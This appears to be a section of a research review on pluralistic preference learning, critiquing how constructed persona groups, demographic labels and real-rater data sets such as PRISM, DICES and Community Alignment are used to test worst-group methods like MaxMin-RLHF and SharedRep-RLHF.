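On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF does better for a 1% minority than MaxMin-RLHF does for a 20% one. The majority also gains, scoring 0.693 under SharedRep-RLHF and 0.445 under MaxMin-RLHF when the minority share is 1%. The majority was the lower-scoring group under MaxMin-RLHF at that share, which suggests that the method was not helping even the group it should have favoured.

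On mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF gives the minority higher scores than MaxMin-RLHF up to a 10% minority share, but lower scores at 15% and 20%. A likely reason is that shared traits make up for scarce data but also restrict how far a group's reward can differ from the others, and the restriction outweighs the benefit once the minority has enough comparisons of its own. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that MaxMin-RLHF's higher minority scores at these shares come at the majority's expense. That is true at 20%, where the majority scores 0.522 under MaxMin-RLHF and 0.599 under SharedRep-RLHF. At 15%, however, the majority also scores slightly higher under MaxMin-RLHF, with 0.538 against 0.530.

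The exact crossover point is uncertain. MaxMin-RLHF's score drops from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rises from 1% to 5%. Scarcity of data can't explain that drop, and chance differences between training runs may be part of it. The weakness at small shares is clearer, because it appears in both tasks. By the argument from control, this failure is serious, because the method served a small minority poorly even when it was given clean labels and everyone's group membership, and a real 1% minority would hardly be easier to learn about.

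With constructed groups, researchers can easily design a test in which the smaller group is not the one with the lower reward. In a preliminary dialogue experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues, the majority wants answers that are 30% helpful and 70% harmless, the minority cares only about helpfulness, and the majority has the lower scores. At a 1% minority share, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as a success, but the majority's average fell from −0.119 to −0.329. SharedRep-RLHF therefore did worse by the worst-group standard, which both methods are meant to follow. Its win rate for the majority, measured against a policy trained with the true scores, was slightly higher, at 43% compared with 41%.

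### Constructions still in use in 2026

GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B are outdated, and there is no reason to expect gains of the same size on current models. But researchers still use constructed groups. One recent example is Brodkey and colleagues' personas, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to allocate a limited amount of human feedback, also uses the persona recipe. A model predicts everyone's preferences, and the method replaces some of these predictions with people's actual choices, giving priority to people whom the model predicts badly and to a designated group. The study uses six collections of synthetic personas, called Roleplay, and regional subsets of OpinionQA, a set of opinion-survey questions. The base model is Qwen3-4B.

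The designated group is a random 10% of the personas. Random selection suits a test of whether extra priority reaches the marked group, because a group with distinctive tastes would make the result harder to interpret. With true labels for 20% of the comparisons, the method recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between a policy trained only on the model's predictions and one trained only on true labels. Ding and colleagues trained policies only on the Roleplay collections, so the "human" feedback in that result is synthetic.

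The opposing tastes from *Personalized Soups* are also still in use. Kim's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, studies federated learning, in which users' data stay on their own devices and only model updates are sent to a server. Kim asked whether the server should keep one shared reward model or several. In either case, each user's copy then adapts to that user's data. For a controlled test, Kim simulated 40 users in four equal groups by crossing a taste for elementary or PhD-level answers with a taste for humorous or serious ones. Kim used a very small model, Qwen2-0.5B.

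The results were easy to interpret because the groups were known. With four server models, the clustering recovered the four groups exactly. It merged some groups when there were three models and split some when there were five, and accuracy was lower in both cases. The single shared model started at about 50% accuracy overall, with above 60% for two groups and below 40% for the other two. After about ten updates on each user's own data, it had become more accurate than the four separate models in every group.

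Kim ran the same comparison on the choices of 34 real annotators who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. The single model again beat the separate models after adaptation, so results from the constructed groups correctly predicted the final ranking, but not the ranking before adaptation. Before adaptation, the single model was already ahead among the real annotators, whereas separate models were ahead among the simulated users, to whom Kim had given opposing tastes.

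## The case that constructed groups make the problem too easy

An experimenter who can give simulated users opposing tastes, as Kim did, can also make the problem easier in other ways, such as keeping each user's tastes consistent or giving every group a shared trait. A method may then succeed on an easier problem than real users pose.

### Disagreement by design

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of predicting individual users' choices on three data sets. The first, P-Soups, contains the opposing tastes from *Personalized Soups*. In the second, a variant of PersonalLLM, each of eight reward models simulates one user. The third, TL;DR, records which of two summaries of a Reddit post real annotators preferred, and Dong and colleagues used only the labels from the five annotators who had labelled the most.

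| Data set | Users | Pairs with any dissent | Pairs with at least 30% dissent | Users' agreement with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the near-universal disagreement in P-Soups to how the data set was constructed, and warn that it may limit how well results carry over to real applications. The next table gives each method's average accuracy with the largest training set. None of the eight methods optimizes worst-group performance, so the table compares the data sets and does not test the worst-group objective.

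| Method | How it predicts a user's choice | P-Soups | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained reward model | No training on these data | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Retrieval | A language model sees the user's choices on three similar prompts | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Single reward model | One model for everyone's combined choices | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Conditional reward model | One model, with the user's ID in the prompt | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
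| Individual reward models | A separate model for each user | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Variational preference learning | One model, plus a code inferred from the user's choices | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Group Preference Optimization | An added module that learns from a few of the user's choices | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Personalized reward model | One model, plus a learned code for each user | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

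The personalized reward model beats the single one by 37 points on P-Soups, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on TL;DR. Training a separate model for each user gains 31 points on P-Soups but loses 2 on TL;DR. On the real data in TL;DR, every method except retrieval scores between 0.59 and 0.68, and the model not trained on those data ranks second. Someone who had tested only on P-Soups would have greatly overestimated how much personalization helped for the five TL;DR annotators.

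The gains are much larger on PersonalLLM than on TL;DR, even though strong dissent is more common in TL;DR (27% of pairs against 16%). A lack of disagreement among real people therefore doesn't explain the smaller gains on TL;DR. The models failed to predict the real annotators' disagreements.

They also failed to predict much of what the annotators agreed on. Always predicting the majority's choice would be right 81% to 87% of the time for each TL;DR annotator, while the single reward model was right 64% of the time. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of individual users. They suggest that human consistency is at most 0.9, which would make the gap on TL;DR up to 26 points, but most of that gap is not due to personal taste. The near-tie on TL;DR is therefore weak evidence that personalization can't help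 real people. The base model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and a stronger one might show clearer differences between the methods.

The real data are even less informative about minorities. Dong and colleagues count a user as a minority if that user agrees with the majority vote less than half the time. By that definition, neither TL;DR nor P-Soups has any minority users. Their findings about minorities come from one PersonalLLM user, itself a reward model, which agreed with the majority 33% of the time. The single reward model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, the personalized one with 57% and the individual one with 71%. Group Preference Optimization reached 81%, but fell below chance for two of the other seven users. The individual models have the highest accuracy for the worst-served user, although the personalized model has a higher average.

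Defenders of constructed data can point out that P-Soups was not easy for every model. The conditional reward model stayed at about 50% there with either 1,000 or 50,000 training samples. This failure is relevant to group robust preference optimization, which also relies on a label in the prompt. It need not recur, because a country's name has more meaning than a user ID and Ramesh and colleagues train differently. Still, the built-in disagreement in P-Soups exposed a weakness that was not visible in the TL;DR scores, where the conditional model did about as well as the others.

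Built-in disagreement can exaggerate the harms of personalization as well as its benefits. Dong and colleagues warn of a "personalization tax", a loss of safety and reasoning ability. On a standard test of reward models, training individual models on P-Soups cut the safety score from 0.92 to 0.82 and the reasoning score from 0.84 to 0.77. On TL;DR neither score fell. But the single, unpersonalized reward model dropped further on P-Soups, to 0.70 on safety and 0.58 on reasoning. The more likely cause is the data set, which rewards traits such as unfriendliness.

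### Users who never contradict themselves

The simulated users in P-Soups and PersonalLLM always make the same choice when they face the same pair, but real people sometimes choose differently. Dong and colleagues note that survey researchers consider a reliability of 0.7 to 0.9 desirable, and that answers become less stable when people have no strong view or when the options barely differ. They could not measure how consistent the TL;DR annotators were, because that requires asking the same person the same question twice.

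This matters more for worst-group training than for ordinary training, because inconsistent choices raise a group's lowest possible loss just as disagreement among its members does. Suppose group A picks its favoured answer 90% of the time and group B 65% of the time. If a group's consistency is c, that minimum is

−c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c)

which is 0.33 for A and 0.65 for B, close to the 0.69 of an untrained model.

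In GR-DPO with a weight step of 0.01, the gap of 0.32 multiplies the ratio of B's weight to A's by about 25 over 1,000 rounds. If the groups started with equal weights, B would then hold 96% of the total, even though the model already predicts B as well as possible. This would do little harm to a model with unlimited capacity, since no update could improve either group on average. But a model with limited capacity may lose accuracy on A for a tiny gain on B, and the worst-group objective won't penalize this until A's loss exceeds 0.65. At that point the model gives A's favoured answer a probability of only about 53%, instead of the correct 90%.

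MaxMin-RLHF has a related problem. Suppose each group's scores for two answers average zero. A's consistency then implies a score of 1.10 for its favourite, and B's implies only 0.31. Suppose also that the groups want the same answer on half the prompts and opposite answers on the other half. The policy always gives the shared favourite, and gives A's favourite on a share p of the contested prompts. A's average reward is 1.10p and B's is 0.31(1 − p). Without the penalty for departing from the reference model, the max-min rule sets p = 0.22, where the two averages are equal. Group B therefore gets its preferred answer on 78% of the contested prompts because its choices were noisier. One could defend that outcome if B's members had more at stake, but if anything their choices suggest that they care less or are less attentive.

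Mukherjee and colleagues state, as a general result, that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose own ideal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most widely over different answers. This can't hold for every way of scaling rewards, because adding a constant to one group's scores changes its reward but not its ideal policy. When the groups' rewards are on a common scale, though, the result fits the example, because noisy choices produce nearly equal scores, which leave the ideal policy spread out.

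Perfect consistency also makes groups easier to discover, which may help explain why MaxMin-RLHF sorted its simulated users without a mistake. If people from two groups with opposite tastes were sorted by five choices each, fewer than 1% would end up in the wrong group if they followed their taste 90% of the time, compared with about 24% if they followed it 65% of the time.

Experimenters can answer this criticism by adding noise, for example by reversing 10% of one group's labels and 35% of another's, then checking whether a worst-group method gives the second group too much weight. They also know each group's lowest possible loss, so they can subtract it and train on the excess. For real groups, they would have to estimate that minimum by repeating questions. If lapses are independent, a person who reports their true preference 90% of the time gives the same answer twice 82% of the time.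 For a person who reports it 65% of the time, the figure is 54.5%. The criticism is fair to experiments that used noiseless users, but constructed groups are still the best place to study the problem.

### Answers that please everyone

In the film-review experiment of Chakraborty and colleagues, a review could be both positive and short, though this would not have been apparent from the groups' choices. If length and sentiment are unrelated, a rule that picks the more positive review and a rule that picks the shorter one will pick different reviews in half of all pairs. Measures of disagreement, including those of Dong and colleagues, describe only the answers already in the data, but a language model can write a new answer that satisfies both rules.

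Two groups with compatible preferences are an easy case for a max-min method, because one policy can satisfy both. Success in that case is little evidence of how the method will perform when one group has to lose. For example, GR-IPO's advantage was less secure when Ramesh and colleagues gave their simulated groups preferences that really conflicted.

One could answer that neglecting a group is hardest to excuse when its wishes are compatible with those of other groups. Real groups probably also agree about a lot, so a test made only of direct conflicts would overstate how much they disagree.

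Known scoring rules at least let researchers check how much conflict a test contains. Mukherjee and colleagues trained policies on the true scores as an upper reference. On film reviews, that policy scored 0.848 for the majority and 0.808 for the minority, so one policy could serve both groups well. On mathematics, where the majority preferred brevity and the minority preferred elaborate reasoning, it scored 0.784 and 0.415. The two groups' scales aren't strictly comparable, and a small model may just be bad at Socratic reasoning, but the mathematics task looks much more like a real conflict. SharedRep-RLHF also did worse than MaxMin-RLHF on this task at the larger minority shares.

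### Tests that fit the method

Mukherjee and colleagues write openly that SharedRep-RLHF "is designed to exploit" the taste for brevity that both groups have in their film-review test.

The test groups match the method's assumptions in more than having one shared taste. The method requires each group's mixture weights to be non-negative and add up to one, as the weights in the scoring formulas do. The formulas use two ingredients in all, and the reported film-review results use K = 2 shared traits. Mukherjee and colleagues chose that value after comparing several, because it gave a good balance between the groups and the highest win rates, although K = 32 gave the minority a higher average score. They therefore didn't simply copy K from the formulas, but the test population still comes from the family of populations that the method assumes.

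Other constructions have the same feature. Chakraborty and colleagues gave MaxMin-RLHF the right number of groups, and PersonalLLM's users suit any method that represents people as weighted sums. Nobody knows how many preference groups a real population contains, or whether it divides into groups at all.

Control is still a good reason to run such a test, and a method can lose even when the constructed groups suit it. In the mathematics task, both groups valued correctness, which gave SharedRep-RLHF a shared trait to use. But when the minority supplied 20% of the data, SharedRep-RLHF's answers beat those of the policy trained on true scores only 22.8% of the time by the minority's standard, compared with 31.7% for MaxMin-RLHF.

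A test that gradually weakens the assumption is still missing. Mukherjee and colleagues could keep the film reviews and lower the weight that the minority gives to brevity from 30% to zero, then make the minority prefer length. At some point, learning from the majority should start to hurt the minority. Knowing where that happens would be more useful to a developer than another result at 30%, because a developer with real users has to guess how much their groups have in common.

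### The same model as voter and judge

In Chakraborty and colleagues' persona experiment, GPT-4 supplied the preferences and later judged the trained policies. If GPT-4 is wrong about what a type of person prefers, it can make the same mistake both times, and the score won't show it. It would take a separate test to find out whether personas choose as real people do, but the published win rates already show that the judge's ratings depended on more than the groups' opposing tastes.

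In one pair of instructions, one asks for friendly, funny answers and the other for unfriendly ones. If GPT-4 had judged only on that contrast, every answer that won with one group would have lost with the other, and the two win rates against the original model would add up to 100%. They add up to 113% for MaxMin-RLHF and 108% for the single reward model trained on equal groups. The totals for the expertise and detail pairs are also above 100%. Either the same answer can partly satisfy instructions that look like opposites, or GPT-4 favored something about the new answers in both roles, such as their general quality or length. In both cases, part of the gain doesn't come from serving groups that want different things.

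The samples are also too small. With only 50 prompts, MaxMin-RLHF's 57.5% for the group that wanted simple explanations is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 44% to 71%. Reducing the standard error from 7 points to 1 would take 2,500 prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues report no error bars. All the policies answered the same prompts, so the differences between their win rates may be more reliable than the win rates themselves, but checking that would require the results for each prompt.

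Mukherjee and colleagues do report margins, but these probably reflect variation between test answers and not between training runs. The margins on their mathematics scores are 0.002 to 0.004, far too small to account for the odd drop in MaxMin-RLHF's minority score between shares of 1% and 5%. The paper's measure of Socratic reasoning is also circular, because the same purpose-trained reward model helped to label the preferences and to score the results.

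These are faults in particular experiments, and they are easy to fix. A simulated judge can compare answers to 2,500 prompts in an afternoon, while recruiting enough members of a small real minority might take months. A second judge from another developer would show whether the gains depend on using GPT-4 as the judge. Rules such as text length need no judge. Scoring a policy by the rule that defines a group is also reasonable if the question is only whether the training algorithm works. The circularity becomes a problem when someone presents the score as evidence about people.

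### Random partitions as a control

Randomly partitioning the data without relabelling it creates groups with no built-in disagreement. A worst-group method then has no disadvantaged group to protect, so any protection it appears to provide is measurement error.

The theory behind MaxMin-RLHF gives the right answer here. Its bound on the harm from pooling depends on ε, which measures how distinctive a group's choices are and is zero when all groups choose alike. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that ε is above zero, so their theorem does not apply to a random partition, but setting ε to zero in the bound gives no guaranteed harm.

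A table of test results can show a large gap between groups that a model serves equally well. Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns people to five groups and tests a model on 100 pairs from each, and the model's true accuracy is 65% for every group. Each group's measured accuracy then has a standard error of 4.8 points. On average, the lowest of the five will be about 59.5% and the highest about 70.5%, a gap of 11 points.

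The problem gets worse if someone then tries to help the "worst" group, because even a treatment that does nothing will seem to work. When that group is tested again on 100 new pairs, its expected accuracy is 65%, an apparent gain of 5.5 points. With 1,000 pairs per group, the spurious gap between the best and worst groups shrinks to 3.5 points, and with 20 groups of 100 pairs it grows to about 18. Many of the advantages that papers report for worst-group methods are smaller than that.

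Chance differences between groups can also distort training. If one group's training loss is 0.05 higher by luck and stays that way, a GR-DPO weight step of 0.01 multiplies its relative weight by about 150 over 10,000 rounds. Training would then focus mostly on an arbitrary set of people. Mukherjee and colleagues show that the worst-off group quickly becomes harder to identify as groups grow more alike. Their guarantee requires data that grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the difference in entropy between the ideal policy of the lowest-reward group and that of its nearest rival, so halving Δ requires 16 times as much data. Constructed groups with opposite tastes may avoid this difficulty, but groups in a real survey could be similar.

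The control keeps everyone's choices, shuffles the people between groups of the same sizes, and repeats the analysis many times. A gap between the original groups is meaningful only if it is larger than nearly all the shuffled gaps. The shuffle should move people rather than single comparisons, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other. Checking whether a training method helps requires retraining on at least a few of the shuffled versions, which takes more compute. The main experiments on MaxMin-RLHF and SharedRep-RLHF include no such control, even though Mukherjee and colleagues were already splitting their data at random and could have added one just by giving both halves the same scoring formula.

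Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly ask researchers who test models on survey data to report uncertainty for small groups and to include questions on which the groups don't differ, so that a model loses credit for inventing a difference. A random partition applies the second idea to a whole data set.

### Personas and populations

Wu and Bodhwani's survey collects 70 studies available up to 14 October 2026. Its main table classifies 29 of them by what the model is meant to do and whose judgments define success. The table includes only studies that compare the model with evidence from an actual population, country or subgroup. Synthetic personas and groups that a method defines for itself don't count, so *PERSONA* is excluded.

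Their reason is that producing many different personas doesn't show how common each one is. The census records behind *PERSONA* may give it a realistic mix of ages, but not a realistic mix of opinions, since Castricato and colleagues added the values and habits separately. Wu and Bodhwani accept that such profiles are useful for testing whether a model can be steered towards a described person, but they think the claim that a model represents a population needs separate evidence.

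The exclusion isn't a judgment of quality. The table also leaves out PRISM, even though its raters are real people from 75 countries, because individual feedback doesn't by itself specify which population a model should match. Wu and Bodhwani did not have a second person classify the studies independently, so some borderline studies could have been classified differently.

Max-min training depends more on which groups are included than training for the average does, because it ignores how common each group is. A defender of MaxMin-RLHF might dismiss the concerns above for the same reason, and Wu and Bodhwani themselves treat helping the worst-off group as a different goal from matching a population. But suppose one persona in a thousand wants every answer in rhyme. Training for the average gives that preference a weight of 0.1%, while max-min training gives it full weight whenever that persona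 has the lowest reward, whether or not any such person exists.

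## The case that demographic labels are also a poor yardstick

Taking the groups from a census is one way to keep out preferences that nobody holds, because a survey firm can find real people in each group. But people aged 55 and over, for example, may have little in common besides their age, and the people whom a model serves badly may be spread across every census category.

Suppose a test has five age bands. In each band, 90% of people have mainstream tastes, and the model predicts their choices with 80% accuracy. The other 10% are a value minority, whose choices it predicts with 30% accuracy, worse than guessing. Every band then scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%. The worst band does as well as the average, so the developer sees no problem.

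A second model predicts the mainstream's choices with 75% accuracy and the minority's with 70%. Its accuracy is 74.5% in every band. A developer who compares models by their accuracy in the worst band would reject this one, although it more than doubles accuracy for the minority and lowers it by only 5 points for everyone else.

How misleading the age bands are depends on how the minority is spread across them. These are the first model's scores under three distributions, each with a 10% minority overall.

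| Minority's share of each band | Lowest band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in all five | 75% | 75% |
| Rising from 6% in the youngest to 14% in the oldest | 73% | 77% |
| 50% in the oldest, none in the others | 55% | 80% |

Age is a good label if the whole minority is in the oldest band. If the minority is only somewhat more common among older people, the youngest and oldest bands differ by 4 points, and each band would need about 940 independent comparisons to make that gap twice its standard error. Which distribution is closer to reality depends on how well recorded attributes predict people's judgments.

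### How much recorded attributes explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten data sets of people's subjective judgments of texts. They predicted each judgment from the person's recorded attributes, with a separate baseline for each text. The attributes explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance. In ANES, a US election survey, the attributes explained more than 70%, probably because such surveys record attributes, such as party loyalty, that are close to the opinions they ask about.

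A label that explains a small share of the variance can still mark a noticeable difference between groups. If two equally large groups split evenly overall on a yes-or-no question, a label that explains 10% of the variance corresponds to about 66% yes in one group and 34% in the other, and a label that explains 1.4% corresponds to about 56% and 44%. The total variance in the ten data sets also includes differences between texts, which no attribute of a rater could explain. But even with a 66% to 34% split, about a third of each group agrees with the other group's majority.

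How much an attribute matters can depend on the subject. In the General Social Survey of Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles but only 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026). For emotional reactions to news, *iNews* (2025) tested 47 attributes and found that most had effect sizes below 0.005. The influence was spread over many attributes, so no single attribute is an obvious basis for dividing people into groups.

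In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) had 262 people rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. With the comment and the other attributes held constant, Black raters' scores were on average 0.29 points higher than White raters' and 0.59 points higher than Hispanic raters', while women's barely differed from men's. The racial differences are too large to ignore, but they are differences between averages. A developer who assumes every member of a group rates like its average member commits the ecological fallacy.

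Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict individuals' judgments. They used data from 5,002 people, who made 111,780 judgments about whether online comments were toxic. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each person. A second version added a layer shared by everyone in the same group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. The control version kept the shared layers but shuffled people between the groups.

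For women, the basic, real-group and shuffled-group versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. For men, they scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The difference between real and shuffled groups was not statistically significant for any attribute. It was hard for demographic labels to improve the scores in this test, because the model had already learned from about 17 judgments by each person, and those may contain whatever information the label could have added.

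The gap of nearly 6 points between men and women is also an unreliable sign that the model serves women worse, because the men and women had mostly rated different comments. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only within a group.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether demographic labels help a model predict the judgments of people absent from its training data. The study trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 judgments by 2,614 people in five tasks, including rating offensiveness, politeness and the safety of chatbot conversations. When the same people supplied the training and test judgments, adding their age, gender, race and education to the input improved the predictions. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each person instead improved them much more, and combining the attributes with the ID brought no further benefit. When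 the test judgments came from new people, the attributes made almost no difference.

The gains for familiar people went mostly to those whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set. People with common combinations saw no consistent gain. The model had apparently used rare combinations to identify individuals instead of learning how groups, such as older women with a college degree, tend to judge.

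Group robust preference optimization could have the same problem, since it puts the group's name in the prompt. If a group is small and the same people provide its training and test comparisons, a gain for the group may be a gain only for those few people. A fair test would need group members whose comparisons were not in the training data.

### Real raters in PRISM and DICES

Two data sets have become standard sources of judgments from real groups, and their designs have opposite weaknesses. One is PRISM, which supplied the questions put to the *PERSONA* personas. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described themselves in a survey and then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They opened each conversation with their own message, received up to four answers and rated each one on a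 slider from "terrible" to "perfect". For many of the conversations, the instructions asked them to choose a subject that touched on their values or that people around them disagreed about.

The UK and US samples roughly match the census, but the data set as a whole has too many White, Western and educated participants, and all of them spoke English. They disagreed even about how important it is for a model to reflect their values. They rated this 54 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 26, while their average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were all between 86 and 89.

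Letting people choose their own topics makes the conversations realistic but makes groups harder to compare. Kirk and colleagues found that some topics were more common in some groups than in others. Two groups may rate a model differently because they have different tastes or because they asked it about different things.

Even so, some of PRISM's groups do differ. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, studied two groups of participants, each born in one region. One group ranked Mistral-7b higher than participants in general did, and the other ranked Llama-2-7b lower. GPT-4o proposed short rules to reproduce each group's choices. The first group's rules suggested a preference for concise answers, while the second group's often favoured more detail. A preference for short answers, which researchers often use to construct groups, may therefore also distinguish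 some real groups. But the evidence is thin. Findeis and colleagues had only 30 comparisons for one group and 80 for the other, had selected them because the group chose Mistral-7b or rejected Llama-2-7b, and tested the rules on the comparisons used to generate them.

Demographics help little in predicting individual choices in PRISM. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a subset that earlier researchers had filtered for comparisons where users' tastes matter. Llama 3.1 8B picked the user's preferred answer 52.0% of the time with no information about the user, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with the user's earlier choices. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point.

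*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of differing subjects. Large pools of raters judged the safety of 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one part, DICES-350, 104 people judged the same 350 conversations on 16 kinds of safety concern, so researchers can compare groups directly, including groups that combine several attributes. *GRASP* (2023) makes such comparisons in a framework for assessing whether disagreement follows group lines. DICES-350 was also one of the five tasks in the 2025 study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues. Even though its raters all judged the same conversations, the labels were not useful for predicting new raters' judgments.

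The main limitation of DICES is the number of raters. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analyses more than 100,000 rater-conversation pairs, but only 10 of the raters identified as Indigenous. If the share of conversations a person calls unsafe has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across individuals, the average for 10 people has a standard error of 6.3 points, however many conversations each person rates. Aroyo and colleagues add that researchers still need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from rater error, badly designed tasks and poor items.

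### When all the answers express the same values

Group differences in older preference data may also be weak because the answers gave people little to disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the study behind the Community Alignment data set, by deliberately writing answers that differed in their values.

The polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had prepared the other three so that two lay at opposite ends of a value dimension and one was balanced. Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian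 Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from emphasizing economic and physical security ("survival") to emphasizing personal autonomy ("self-expression").

In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position but spread widely in every direction. Some of that spread must be chance. If the requests were split evenly across the dimensions, each person made about seven choices per dimension, and the average for someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would have a standard error of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But chance alone would be hard pressed to explain all of the disagreement. The disagreement was largely within countries, so a nationality label would miss much of it.

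The 21 language models varied far less. When they answered the same requests in English, nearly all their average scores fell on the secular side of one dimension and the self-expression side of the other. Only 41% of people had scores in the region the models covered.

That uniformity limits what a preference data set can reveal. Write a person's reward for an answer as a sum over traits, where f(k) is how much of trait k the answer has and w(k) is how much the person likes that trait. Under Bradley–Terry, the choice between answers a and b depends only on

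r(a) − r(b) = Σ w(k) · (f(k; a) − f(k; b))

If both answers are equally secular, the term for that trait is zero, so a person's view of secular values doesn't affect which answer they choose. A devout person and an atheist will then choose the same answer or differ only over style. No training method can recover the weight a person gives to secular values if that weight never affected their choices.

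Developers usually sample candidate answers repeatedly from a model, with some randomness in word choice. Averaged over the models, such sets of four answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. More randomness did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the set contains one kind of answer, another of the same kind is less likely. This method raised the shares to 60% for traditional answers and 53% for survival answers.

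They then tested whether the extra variety helped with training. Using PRISM's opening questions, they compared three sets of candidate answers: repeated samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from one model. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the answer that better fitted a given value, and they trained Llama models on these preferences using four methods, including DPO. Models trained on either of the first two sets beat the untuned model about half the time, which is chance level, while those trained on the deliberately different answers won around 70% to 90% of comparisons.

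A fixed rule, not PRISM's participants, produced the labels in this experiment, so the best evidence about what models can learn from PRISM's answers comes from constructed groups. The same judge also scored the trained models. This circularity weakened the persona experiments, but it does less harm here because the judge stayed the same and only the candidate answers changed.

A finding of "no group difference" in older data is therefore weak evidence that groups agree. Suppose 60% of one group and 20% of another choose a traditional answer when one is available. If only 15% of candidate sets include one, the two groups choose traditional answers 9% and 3% of the time overall. The gap falls from 40 points to 6, and detecting it takes about twelve times as many comparisons. A worst-group method trained on such data would gain little from the group labels, because the groups' losses would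 be nearly the same on most prompts.

The Community Alignment data set applies this remedy. For the opening message of each conversation, three of the four answers come from negatively correlated sampling. The data set contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how often people disagree about the same answers.

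Even with more varied answers, individual differences have not been easy to find. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's reward into a shared part and a personal correction. On 200 English-language users of Community Alignment, the shared part improved accuracy from about 64% to 67%. The personal corrections changed it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They did not help even for users with more than 200 comparisons, and brought no reliable gain on PRISM.

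Constructed groups were again a useful check. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two groups with opposite tastes in the PRISM data, their method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so it can find a difference of that kind. But the planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, and real differences may be subtler. The method also used the fixed internal representation of one existing reward model, which may not have kept the details on which people's values differ. Eldagla and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about what the method can recover, and do not infer that individual preferences are absent.

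### Inferring groups from people's choices

If recorded attributes predict choices poorly, one could ignore them and group people by the choices themselves. MaxMin-RLHF does this by assigning each annotator to one of a few reward models. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, allow people to be mixtures. Their model places answers in a space and gives each person an ideal point there. The closer an answer is to that point, the better the person likes it. The ideal point of person i is a weighted average of K prototypes:

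a(i) = Σ w(i, k) · p(k)

The weights are non-negative and sum to one. Training fits the space, the prototypes and everyone's weights together, and adding a new person requires fitting only that person's weights.

This works very well on constructed groups. Chen and colleagues gave each simulated user one interest, such as art or mathematics, and accuracy approached 100% once the model had as many prototypes as there were interests. In another test, they added colour filters to pictures so that two groups would have different favourites. PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single shared preference. On real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, PAL's accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten.

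Chen and colleagues blame the way such data sets are made. The summary annotators followed strict criteria, and the researchers kept only those who agreed with them often enough. Such a procedure removes people with minority values before anyone looks for them. It may also help explain why personalization helped the five TL;DR annotators only a little in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, since those annotators judged summaries from the same project.

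P-GenRM infers groups less directly. A language model reads a user's earlier choices and current question, writes a description of what the user probably wants, and turns it into weighted criteria for scoring the answers. Another model converts the descriptions into vectors, and K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts these into 50 clusters. Further training adjusts the cluster centres to fit actual choices. To score a new answer, P-GenRM averages scores based on the user's history with scores based on similar users from the same cluster.

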